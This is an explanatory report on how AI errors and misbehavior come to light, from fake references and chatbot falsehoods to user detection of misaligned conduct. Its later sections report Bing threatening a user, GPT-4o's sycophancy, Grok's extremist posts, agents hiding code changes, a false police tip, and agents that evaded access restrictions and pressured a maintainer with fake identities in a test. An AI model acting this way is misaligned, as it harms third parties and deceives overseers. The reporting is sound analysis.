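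Nine months after Vainker first raised concerns, BERA announced 19 retractions, 17 of them from one special section. BERA said outsiders had manipulated the peer review, according to Times Higher Education's *Retractions ‘must be the start of AI slop clean-up’, says critic*. In *BERA's delusional, self-serving retraction statement*, Vainker replies that he had warned about that section the previous August, and that BERA has acted or is acting on about 40 papers he flagged. BERA called his use of stock phrases as evidence "ethically problematic" because it could make writers from outside the English-speaking world look suspect.

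BERA has a point about the fashionable phrases, which are weak evidence against any one paper because people also pick up phrases from what they read. But one of the papers had 21 fake references, which is strong evidence, and Vainker says the retraction took nine months.

#### When the obvious signs disappear

Volunteers rely on signs of AI use that may not last. Authors can delete a chatbot's stray remarks, and newer models invent fewer references. *AI-assisted peer review* cites a test in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's, and both models are now very old. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past".

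The number of fake references in print can rise even as models improve, because more authors may use the models for more of their references. Zhao and colleagues found that the total kept rising through 2025. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the "damage is already done". Fake references already in the literature stay there until a journal removes them.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called the fake citations that Topaz and colleagues counted the "tip of the iceberg" and said inaccurate or biased AI citations are the larger problem. Searches for odd phrases or missing titles won't find those, so someone has to read both the citing paper and the cited one.

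### Checking every paper for four cents

Software can do the simplest part of the job, checking references, without volunteers. Russinovich and colleagues report that scanning a whole conference with RefChecker cost about $0.04 per paper. At that price, checking all of the roughly 7 million publications from 2025 would cost about $280,000, a small sum for the publishing industry.

The larger burden is dealing with the results. Before the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for people to check. At five minutes each, that would take 750 hours. Many flags are also wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* found only 30 hallucinated references, in 14 papers, and most of the suspicious ones were ordinary mistakes or valid variants. An editor who rejected papers based only on the software's flags would punish many people for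 careless typing.

Automatic checks may also become less reliable as fake references spread. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that seem to exist only because other papers cite them. A program that finds such an entry may wrongly mark the work as real.

Checking references before publication has a big advantage over a volunteer's report afterwards, because the author can still fix the list. Several publishers have started doing this. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's tool on submissions to all of its own journals, and Frontiers built its own tool, which flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. PLOS told Retraction Watch in May 2026 that it was still "exploring options". Authors can check their own references with CheckIfExist, a free tool.

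### Retract or correct?

Publishers disagree on how to handle fake references. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions. Johnston bans the authors from resubmitting the paper to her journal.

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, wrote in a commentary on the Lancet letter that a paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. They hope this would make authors more careful. Several Retraction Watch readers made a more direct case for retraction, arguing that nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist, so a fake reference casts doubt on how the author used the others.

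Topaz supports retraction when fabricated references are central to a paper's conclusions, as they may have been in one paper where 18 of 30 references were fabricated. He prefers a correction when they are incidental, and 91% of the affected papers in his audit had only one or two. David Resnik, an ethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, also thinks the reference's role in the paper matters. He and Hosseini argue in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that a fake reference can amount to made-up data when citations are the data, as in a review of earlier studies. This matters because Topaz and colleagues found 57% more fabrication in review articles than in other papers, and doctors' guidelines often rest on reviews.

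Authors who did the reading can still end up with fake references. *谁的锅？* (Li and Mei, 2026) describes a commentary that the journal PNAS retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors said they had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed numbers to turn into formatted references and hadn't checked the output. Most of the dozen or so references in the paper didn't exist. If that account is true, the authors had real sources and lost them in formatting. PNAS retracted the paper anyway, partly because it also contained an AI-generated figure that broke the journal's rules.

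Other journals have been more lenient. Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references* reports that a Polish sports journal will correct papers by its own editor-in-chief, one of which cites 16 sources that don't exist. He denies using AI. If the journal replaces the fake references but leaves the text alone, readers will still have no way to know what the original claims were based on.

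## Public exposure of chatbot and search errors, and what companies did

A company that runs a chatbot or search engine can correct an error much faster than a scientific journal can, because it controls the product. Whether it does depends partly on how it hears about the error. In the best-documented cases, people complained privately, posted on social media, went to a journalist or sued. Some companies changed how the product worked, while others apologized, paid one customer or disputed the complaints.

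### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, its summaries above the search results, to everyone in the United States. Users soon posted strange ones. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* describes suggestions to put nontoxic glue in pizza and gasoline in spaghetti. The writer also ran a search and confirmed that Google was recommending eating one to three rocks a day, an idea from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

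Google gave the fullest explanation in *AI Overviews*, a blog post published about a week after the screenshots began to spread. It said that the system had repeated jokes it found on the web, and had mostly not made things up the way a chatbot might. Hardly any serious page discusses how many rocks to eat, but a geological software company had republished the satirical article on its website. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum.

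Google also said that a "very large number" of the screenshots were fake, including some about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars, and advised people to run the search themselves. But once Google has changed the results, someone who can't reproduce an answer can't tell whether the screenshot was fake or Google had fixed the fault, so Platformer's early check is stronger evidence than a later one.

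By the time of the post, Google had made more than a dozen technical changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions that shouldn't produce a summary, relied less on satirical content, and limited its use of forum posts in answers that might mislead people. It also stopped showing summaries for some searches where they weren't helping.

Google reported that its AI summaries had broken its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million of the unique queries where they appeared. Those policies concern harmful or obscene material, so the figure isn't an error rate, and a summary could get an ordinary fact wrong without being counted.

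The recommendation to use glue may have continued after the changes. On June 12, a photo caption in the Fortune article *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) still called it a "persistent recommendation". A caption is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat a company's list of fixes as proof that a fault is gone.

#### How often the summaries err now

In spring 2026 the startup Oumi, working for the New York Times, tested Google's AI Overviews with 4,326 searches. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 85% of the answers were correct when Google used its Gemini 2 model and 91% when it used Gemini 3. Google says the study has "serious holes".

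The answers also became harder to check. The share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't back up rose from 37% to 56%. Combining the figures gives the share of all answers that were both correct and possible to confirm from the links:

Gemini 2: 0.85 × 0.63 = 54%

Gemini 3: 0.91 × 0.44 = 40%

Users of the newer version were therefore less likely to get a wrong answer, but also less likely to be able to confirm a correct one by clicking.

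The larger study by Xu and colleagues, which found 11% of claims unsupported, used trending searches from March and April 2026. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, or about one claim for every three summaries. Some of these summaries were probably right when Google showed them, since a weather page, for example, may have changed before the researchers captured it. The researchers also didn't read social media pages. If those pages supported every claim they could have supported, the unsupported share would fall from 11% to about 5%.

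Xu and colleagues tested whether the sources supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. The advice to eat rocks would have passed their test because Google had linked to a page that recommended it.

The study's data suggest that Google kept its promise about forums. Reddit accounted for less than 1% of the sources cited. Social media and similar sites together made up 14%, compared with half of the ordinary links on the same results pages. However, the study has no figures from May 2024 for comparison.

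### Two customer service bots

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even after traveling. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the discount, and learned from the airline's staff that the chatbot was wrong.

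According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot on February 5, 2023. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. But the airline refused the refund, and later told the tribunal that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information.

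Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He added that Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. In February 2024, a year after the airline admitted the error, he ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the error may have come from a fixed script rather than a language model. The decision doesn't record whether the airline corrected the answer for other customers.

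Anysphere, the startup that makes the coding assistant Cursor, reacted much faster in April 2025. Some users had been logged out when they switched computers. One asked customer support about it, and an AI system called "Sam" replied by email with a policy it had invented, that each subscription covered only one device as a security feature.

The user complained on Reddit, and others announced that they were canceling their subscriptions. A Cursor representative corrected the claim three hours after the post, according to Fisher (2025) in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, but the story had already spread among programmers, according to Goldman (2025) in *A customer support AI went rogue*. Cofounder Michael Truell said that Cursor now labeled AI replies to support emails and had refunded the user, in remarks quoted by Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support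 Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The company had also fixed the bug that caused the logouts.

The user who raised the alarm believed the policy was real and was angry about it. Publicity helped because it put the reply in front of people at the company, who recognized that the policy was false. If Sam had invented a policy that annoyed nobody, customers might have followed it for months.

### Documents that readers exposed

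In May 2025 two American newspapers printed a summer supplement with a list of recommended books by real authors, but more than half of the books didn't exist. The list credited Min Jin Lee with a novel called *Nightshade Market*, which she said she had not written.

*Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reports that the Philadelphia Inquirer published the supplement on May 15 and the Chicago Sun-Times on May 18, and that the list became notorious on May 20 after someone posted a photo of it. The Public's Radio reproduces a post by another reader, who found a printed copy and photographed herself with it to show that the list was real.

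In an interview for 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, the writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted using AI and said he was amazed to have missed such an obvious mistake. The Sun-Times published a response within hours. Its owner decided not to charge subscribers for that edition, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*. Both papers removed the supplement from their digital editions.

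King Features, which had supplied the supplement, fired Buscaglia. It already had a strict policy against using AI to create material, but it wasn't clear who at the company was responsible for editing his work. The Inquirer's publisher said its newsroom had played no part in the supplement, and apparently everyone involved assumed that someone else had checked the books.

A reader can expose a fake novel by checking a library catalog, but it took more knowledge to find the errors in the consulting firm Deloitte's report for the Australian government on the system behind its welfare compliance rules. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, told the media about the errors, which included references to nonexistent research papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

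The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released its correspondence with Deloitte. On August 22, 2025, about seven weeks after the date on the report, a journalist sent the department a list of suspect references. The list included two works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that they didn't exist. The department contacted Deloitte that afternoon and asked for an answer by the end of the day. Five days later the same journalist asked about errors in the report's case citations, according to a second set of documents from the department.

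Deloitte's staff apologized at once but told the department the errors were only poorly transcribed citations. By the department's account, the firm didn't tell it that AI had probably contributed to them. The department learned this from a letter Deloitte had sent to the finance ministry, and then demanded that the firm return the last A$97,587 of its fee.

On September 26 Deloitte delivered a corrected report and said that its findings and recommendations hadn't changed. It had also added a note about AI to the methodology. The firm said the note covered an AI tool that the department had approved for technical work, not the use of AI to complete citations. In an October letter, Deloitte (2025) apologized again and accepted that its staff had not followed the appropriate review processes.

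### Two quieter cases from 2026

When people searched for two Munich publishers, Google's AI Overviews described the companies as involved in scams and subscription traps. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) explains that the system had confused them with other companies that were suspect. None of the linked pages made the connection. The publishers sent Google a formal demand to stop, but Google didn't respond adequately.

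They then sued. According to PPC Land, the court heard the case on April 23, 2026, and on May 28 issued a temporary injunction against repeating most of the claims. The false texts had already stopped appearing, but Google hadn't made a promise, backed by a penalty, to keep them from returning, and the judges saw nothing to prevent its system from generating them again.

Google argued that users could check the links. The court replied that a company is normally liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. Google says the decision isn't final, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the company is set to appeal.

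Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough", and its ordinariness is probably why it didn't spread as a joke. Someone who had never heard of these publishers would have no reason to doubt the answer, and only the publishers had much reason to fight it.

In a case reported in September, the FBI says an Oregon man used manipulated, or "poisoned", Google AI Overviews to convince women that he played football in the NFL. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* that the man and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. If a woman doubted his story and searched for his name, Google might have confirmed it and made her more confident in the lie.

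### Which responses remove more than one error

| Response | Example | Errors it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one answer | Google takes down summaries that break its policies | That answer, perhaps only for a while |
| Showing the feature less often | Google stopped summarizing answers to many nonsensical questions | All errors on those questions, along with any useful answers |
| Changing the sources or the model | Google limited satire and forum posts, and later moved to Gemini 3 | Errors with the same cause, including ones nobody has reported |
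| Labeling | Cursor marked its AI replies | None, but readers know they may need to check |
| Refund, apology or dismissal | Air Canada, Deloitte and King Features | None in later output |
| Silence or denial | Google's handling of the Munich publishers' demand | None |

Changing the sources is the most valuable of these when the company has correctly identified the cause. Jokes on forums could have produced bad answers to thousands of questions that nobody had posted about. The change wouldn't have protected the Munich publishers, though, because the system had combined information about different companies.

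Showing summaries less often reliably reduces errors, but it also removes correct answers. At the error rate Oumi measured, hiding 100 summaries removes about nine wrong answers and 91 right ones. That may be worthwhile where mistakes are dangerous, and people still get the ordinary links. Google seems to decide by topic. Xu and colleagues saw summaries for 7.5% of political searches but 26.6% of health searches. Google doesn't publish its criteria, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has hidden summaries on the topics where its answers are worst.

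Refunds give companies only a weak reason to fix errors. If one in 100 misled customers pursued a claim as far as Moffatt did and won C$812, the airline would pay about C$8 per misled customer. The decision may matter more, since other companies can learn from it that they are responsible for what their chatbots say.

King Features had already banned what Buscaglia did, but the ban failed because nobody looked up the titles. Firing him didn't add a check on the next supplement.

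### Why the funniest errors spread

Anyone can see that advice to put glue on pizza is wrong, and one screenshot is enough to share the joke. A wrong tax threshold is harder to expose because it looks just like a correct one. People can share it as an error only if they know the right figure, and they have little reason to unless their friends care.

Absurd errors can be a small share of all errors but most of the ones people see. A hypothetical system might make 1,000 absurd errors, of which one in 100 goes viral, and 100,000 plausible errors, of which one in 100,000 does. The public would then see ten absurd errors and one plausible one. If the company fixed every absurd error, the embarrassing posts would almost stop, but about 99% of the errors would remain.

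Google said practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before screenshots of its answer spread, so the answer became famous without reaching many people who wanted advice. The company has an interest in saying so, but it pointed to public data on search volumes. It also reported seeing new nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. The number of viral posts therefore partly reflected how hard people were trying to get bad answers.

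Fisher mentions two other chatbots. A customer of the delivery company DPD got its chatbot to swear and write a poem about how terrible the company was, which did little harm to anyone but DPD. New York City's chatbot, by contrast, gave small business owners advice that would have led them to break the law. Both made the news, so plausible errors like New York's don't always stay hidden, but it usually takes someone who knows the rules to notice them.

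Some errors also please the people who receive them. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) presents research on searches for subjects such as "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea. Someone who already believes a conspiracy theory has little reason to post online that an answer supporting it is wrong.

None of this shows that plausible errors are especially common in medicine or finance. In the data from Xu and colleagues, the cited pages supported about 95% of claims about health and 91% of those about business and finance, compared with 89% overall, though the health figure comes from only 74 summaries. A false claim about medicine can do far more damage than one about sports, but viral posts don't measure how often errors occur or how much damage they do.

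### Does embarrassment work faster than a complaint?

There is a good argument for embarrassing companies anyway, which is that they respond.

| Case | How the company learned of the error | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Viral post | Public correction in three hours |
| Sun-Times | Viral photo | Public response in hours, supplement withdrawn within two days |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Viral screenshots | More than a dozen changes in about a week |
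| Deloitte | Journalist's questions | Corrected report in five weeks |
| Air Canada | Private complaint | Admission three days after the screenshot, order to pay a year later |
| Munich publishers | Formal legal demand | No adequate reply, then an injunction |

Journalists can also make institutions act. An article about Deloitte's report appeared on August 22, and a letter from Deloitte refers to a discussion with Australia's finance ministry about it on August 25.

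But the table probably exaggerates the difference. Private complaints that companies settle quickly don't usually lead to a court decision or news story, so the ones people know about are mostly those that went badly. Posts that companies ignored are missing too, like the early complaint about Twitter's image cropping that hardly anyone noticed. The slow cases also involved money or legal liability, which companies have more reason to fight over than a recipe. Air Canada took only three days to admit that its chatbot was wrong.

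A formal report can get a quick response if it attracts publicity. On July 15, 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated Google's AI search features an "unacceptable risk" for children, after more than 2,600 searches from child accounts. Bonggolto (2026) reported the findings that afternoon in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* and added Google's rebuttal less than four hours later. A rebuttal doesn't fix the failures, but the audit covered some that a child would be unlikely to post as a joke, such as poor answers to searches about a mental health crisis.

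Courts can also keep pressure on a company after public ridicule fades. A company that apologizes for one bad answer has made no binding promise about the next. If the Munich injunction stands, Google will face legal consequences for repeating the claims.

Public embarrassment probably works best at getting companies to fix errors that are easy to mock and easy to correct. To test this, researchers would need to compare equally serious errors, some reported publicly and others privately, and record how long each took to fix and whether it came back. The companies are best placed to supply this information, including for complaints that never became public.

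## Users as early detectors of misaligned behavior

An AI system's behavior is *misaligned* when it departs from what the developer or user intended. A system can misbehave in this way without getting a fact wrong, for example by praising a terrible business plan, threatening the person it is talking to, or breaking into somebody else's server to finish a task. When Google's AI advised people to put glue on pizza, it wasn't misaligned, because it was summarizing web pages as Google intended, but doing it badly.

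Some episodes contain both a factual error and bad behavior. In February 2023, someone asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where to see the latest *Avatar* film, and it insisted that the year was still 2022. Anyone could check the year on a phone. When the user objected, the chatbot replied, "You have not been a good user." Users don't need to look anything up to recognize that a search engine shouldn't scold them.

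### Which kinds a user can see

People check facts against a source but judge conduct by their own expectations, which may come from how the system behaved last week, what they told it to do, or ordinary manners. Rude replies are easier to recognize than most hallucinations because users don't need specialist knowledge to spot them. Other misconduct leaves little or no trace in the conversation.

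| Conduct | Where it shows | Why a user might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and insults | In the reply | They are hard to miss |
| Flattery | In the reply, but mostly over many replies | It is pleasant, and the user may believe it |
| Deceit | In the reply, if the user has other evidence | It looks like a true statement or an honest mistake |
| Silence about a problem with the work | In the work itself | Nothing in the reply looks wrong |
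| A hidden change to code or records | In files and logs | The user reads only the summary |
| Unauthorized action elsewhere | On someone else's system | The user never looks there |

Anthropic researchers describe less visible misaligned behavior in case studies of AI agents, such as altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. Someone who read only the agent's closing message would probably miss all of these.

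Deceit is hard for users to identify. If an agent writes that it has tested a program and the log contains no test, the user can see that the statement is false but not whether it was deceit or a hallucination. The user has caught the error either way, but the developer needs to know which it was to fix it.

### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft opened the Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023, and within days they were posting hostile replies from it. The chatbot told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a two-hour conversation in which it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

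Microsoft said conversations of 15 or more questions could draw the model into a tone the company hadn't intended. On February 17 it limited people to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. The limits also ended harmless long conversations, and Microsoft began raising them a few days later.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behavior would be "impossible to discover in the lab." That may be true, but a person using a trial version had already encountered it and, in November 2022, complained on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot had become rude and had dismissed a threat to report it. The complaint got wide attention only after the launch, when outsiders came across it. It isn't clear whether anyone who worked on the chatbot had read it.

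### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Users were also early to notice GPT-4o's fawning in April 2025, and this time OpenAI has explained in some detail what its own checks had found. Researchers call such behavior *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model pursues human approval, for instance by exploiting the quirks of its human raters instead of improving its answers.

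OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It hadn't announced the change in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but people noticed. VentureBeat (2025) reports widespread complaints that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. A post on OpenAI's own forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, quotes the chatbot as saying, "You are divine and chosen."

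By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company says it was watching "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", so users don't deserve all the credit. But in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanks everyone who spoke up.

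#### What the tests had shown

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes three kinds of evidence from before the release:

- Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judged this by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and how people used the product.
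- Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy.

OpenAI went with the numbers and released the update, which it now calls the wrong decision.

A trial can mislead even if everyone in it answers honestly. Suppose 950 of 1,000 people like an update one point more than the old version, and 50 find it disturbing and like it ten points less. The average still goes up by 0.45 points. A company that looks only at the average will release the update and then hear from a very large number of people who dislike it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and 5% of them is 25 million people.

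#### How users helped to cause it

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write replies, scoring each reply with several *reward signals*, and making high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each beneficial when looked at separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

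A simplified version with two signals shows how this could happen:

reward = w × main score + (1 − w) × user rating

Suppose an honest reply has a main score of 0.8 and a user rating of 0.5, while a flattering reply has 0.6 and 0.8. If the main score has a weight w of 0.7 and the user rating has the remaining 0.3, the honest reply wins by 0.71 to 0.66. If w falls to 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Training then pushes the model toward flattery, even though no user's taste has changed.

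So the public helped to produce the fault and then helped to expose it, by judging different things each time. A thumbs-up is a quick opinion of one reply. Someone who gets praise for a good idea can't tell from that reply whether a bad idea would have received the same praise. They find out by trying a bad one or by comparing notes with other people. OpenAI similarly said in its first account that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

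The people most at risk were also unlikely to complain, because someone who believes they are divine and chosen has no reason to report the chatbot for agreeing. Reports had to come from users who found the praise absurd, or from friends and family who saw the conversation.

Users also noticed the sudden increase in sycophancy more than the amount of it. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and had no easy fix. Going back to the previous version ended most of the outcry, but users had become used to whatever sycophancy that version had, so their reaction doesn't show that it had none.

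### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users spread the posts within hours. xAI deleted many of them and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

xAI later blamed a change to the software around the model, which had been active for about 16 hours. The change had brought in instructions to be blunt, not to worry about offending people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then repeated the extremist views of some of the users it was replying to. Musk said that it had been too eager to please.

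As with GPT-4o, some users helped to cause the behavior that others reported. Once the problem became widely known, people also deliberately provoked Grok into worse replies, so the number of shocking posts made its replies to ordinary questions look worse than they were. xAI thanked users for their feedback but said it had also noticed the problem itself that morning.

People probably reacted quickly largely because Grok was posting on X, where anyone could read its reply to a neo-Nazi. In a private chat, only the neo-Nazi would have seen the reply, and he might have approved of it.

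### Complaints that were hard to interpret

In August and early September 2025, people complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and they were right. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three faults in the systems that run Claude had intermittently lowered the quality of its output. The faults were not misalignment, but the complaints are a good example of a weak signal, in which many users notice that something is wrong and nobody can tell what it is.

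*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) gives several reasons for the delay. The first bug began on August 5 and initially sent only 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A routine change on August 29 raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.

Suppose that people complain about 1% of normal answers and 5% of faulty ones. If a is the share of requests affected, then

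complaint rate = (1 − a) × 1% + a × 5%

| Share of requests affected | Complaint rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.03% | 3% |
| 16% | 1.64% | 64% |
| 100% | 5% | 400% |

A 3% rise is easy to mistake for normal daily variation. The last row is closer to the GPT-4o update, which went to all users.

The three bugs also had different symptoms on different hardware. One could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, while another just made answers worse. The complaints therefore didn't point to one cause, and users whose requests never reached a faulty server could truthfully reply that Claude was working fine.

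Anthropic said its tests missed the problems users were reporting partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so a post saying that Claude had become stupid gave them little to examine.

Anthropic eventually thanked users for "detailed community reports that helped us identify and isolate these bugs", in a notice quoted in the blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025). It also denied ever lowering quality on purpose to cope with demand, which suggests that some users had suspected this. Those users had correctly noticed a problem but, by Anthropic's account, were mistaken about its cause.

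#### The same problem in 2026

Much the same thing happened the following spring with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes that affected different users at different times.

| Change | Introduced | Undone or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reasoned less by default, to save time | March 4 | April 7 |
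| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 | April 10 |
| A new instruction told Claude to keep its answers short | April 16 | April 20 |

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests and its staff's own use of the product didn't initially reproduce the faults. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic says more of its staff should use the exact version the public gets.

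Anthropic made the first change deliberately and told users about it in the product. Its tests showed only slightly worse results and much faster answers, so it thought the tradeoff was a good one. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the decision. They were mainly telling the developer that it had misjudged what they wanted, rather than detecting a hidden bug.

The short-answers instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic ran broader tests during the investigation, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because people sent feedback from inside the tool or posted "specific, reproducible examples".

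### Actions that no user sees

All of these faults were visible to someone using the system. AI agents can also act on websites and servers that the direct user never visits, and some tests have no user at all.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude sent in a tip, leaving the name and contact fields blank. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

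Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about it until then. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

The spam label probably prevented any harm, but it didn't reveal misconduct by an AI. Even a detective who had read the tip would have had little reason to suspect Claude, because police also receive vague and false tips from people, and this one had no sender to ask. A recipient may correctly reject a message without realizing that it is evidence of a fault in an AI system.

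The false tip was one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world effects. In most of them, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. A user watching such a task might have seen only that it succeeded.

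More serious incidents had also gone unnoticed for a while. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents. The company found three by searching stored records of its tests. It found the fourth, from January, in August, after discovering that the search had left out some of the records.

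#### Who noticed the conduct in the British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. It asked AI agents to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, gave them internet access, and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

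In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

The agents' conduct began on July 25. AISI noticed it on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outbound data traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The monitoring had not flagged the agents' deceit.

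The maintainer had already refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected that it was malicious had opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI credits human review and good security habits with limiting the damage, but mentions no report from either person. They caught the attack but did not alert the people running the test. They probably had no way to, since the agent used false names and nothing pointed to a British government laboratory.

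Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the models' actions affected real people and organizations, though AISI says it found no resulting harm. Conditions were unusual and nobody was using the models in the ordinary way, so the incident doesn't show what ordinary users would miss. It does show that the targets of misconduct can recognize an attack without realizing that an AI is behind it.

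### An obstacle nobody mentions

Misconduct can also be hard to see even when the user has the result in front of them. For example, an agent can discover that a file is missing, finish the job without it and never mention the problem.

Suppose someone asks for a report on 12 months of sales, and the file for March is missing. The model writes the report from the other 11 months and doesn't mention the gap. The total is too low but looks normal. To catch the problem, the user would have to count the months or already know roughly what the total should be.

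Comparing a new model with an old one could even mislead the user. Suppose the old model met an obstacle in 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentioned 90 of them. If the new model meets the same 100 obstacles but mentions only 70, the user sees 20 fewer warnings and may think the new model is more capable. The user would see about the same drop if the new model met only 78 obstacles and still mentioned 90% of them. A tester could tell the two cases apart by setting up the obstacles and counting how many the model mentioned.

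### What visibility depends on

The difference between these cases seems to depend mostly on whether people could compare the behavior with what they had seen before, whether many of them saw the same thing, and whether the effects appeared in the conversation.

| Case | Comparison with earlier behavior | Many people saw the same thing | Effects in the conversation | Known source of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
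| Bing | Little, since the product was new | Yes | Yes | Users and journalists |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes | Users, alongside OpenAI's monitoring |
| Grok | Yes | Yes, in public | Yes | Users, alongside xAI's staff |
| Claude's three bugs | Yes | Only partly | Yes, now and then | Users, who couldn't identify the cause |
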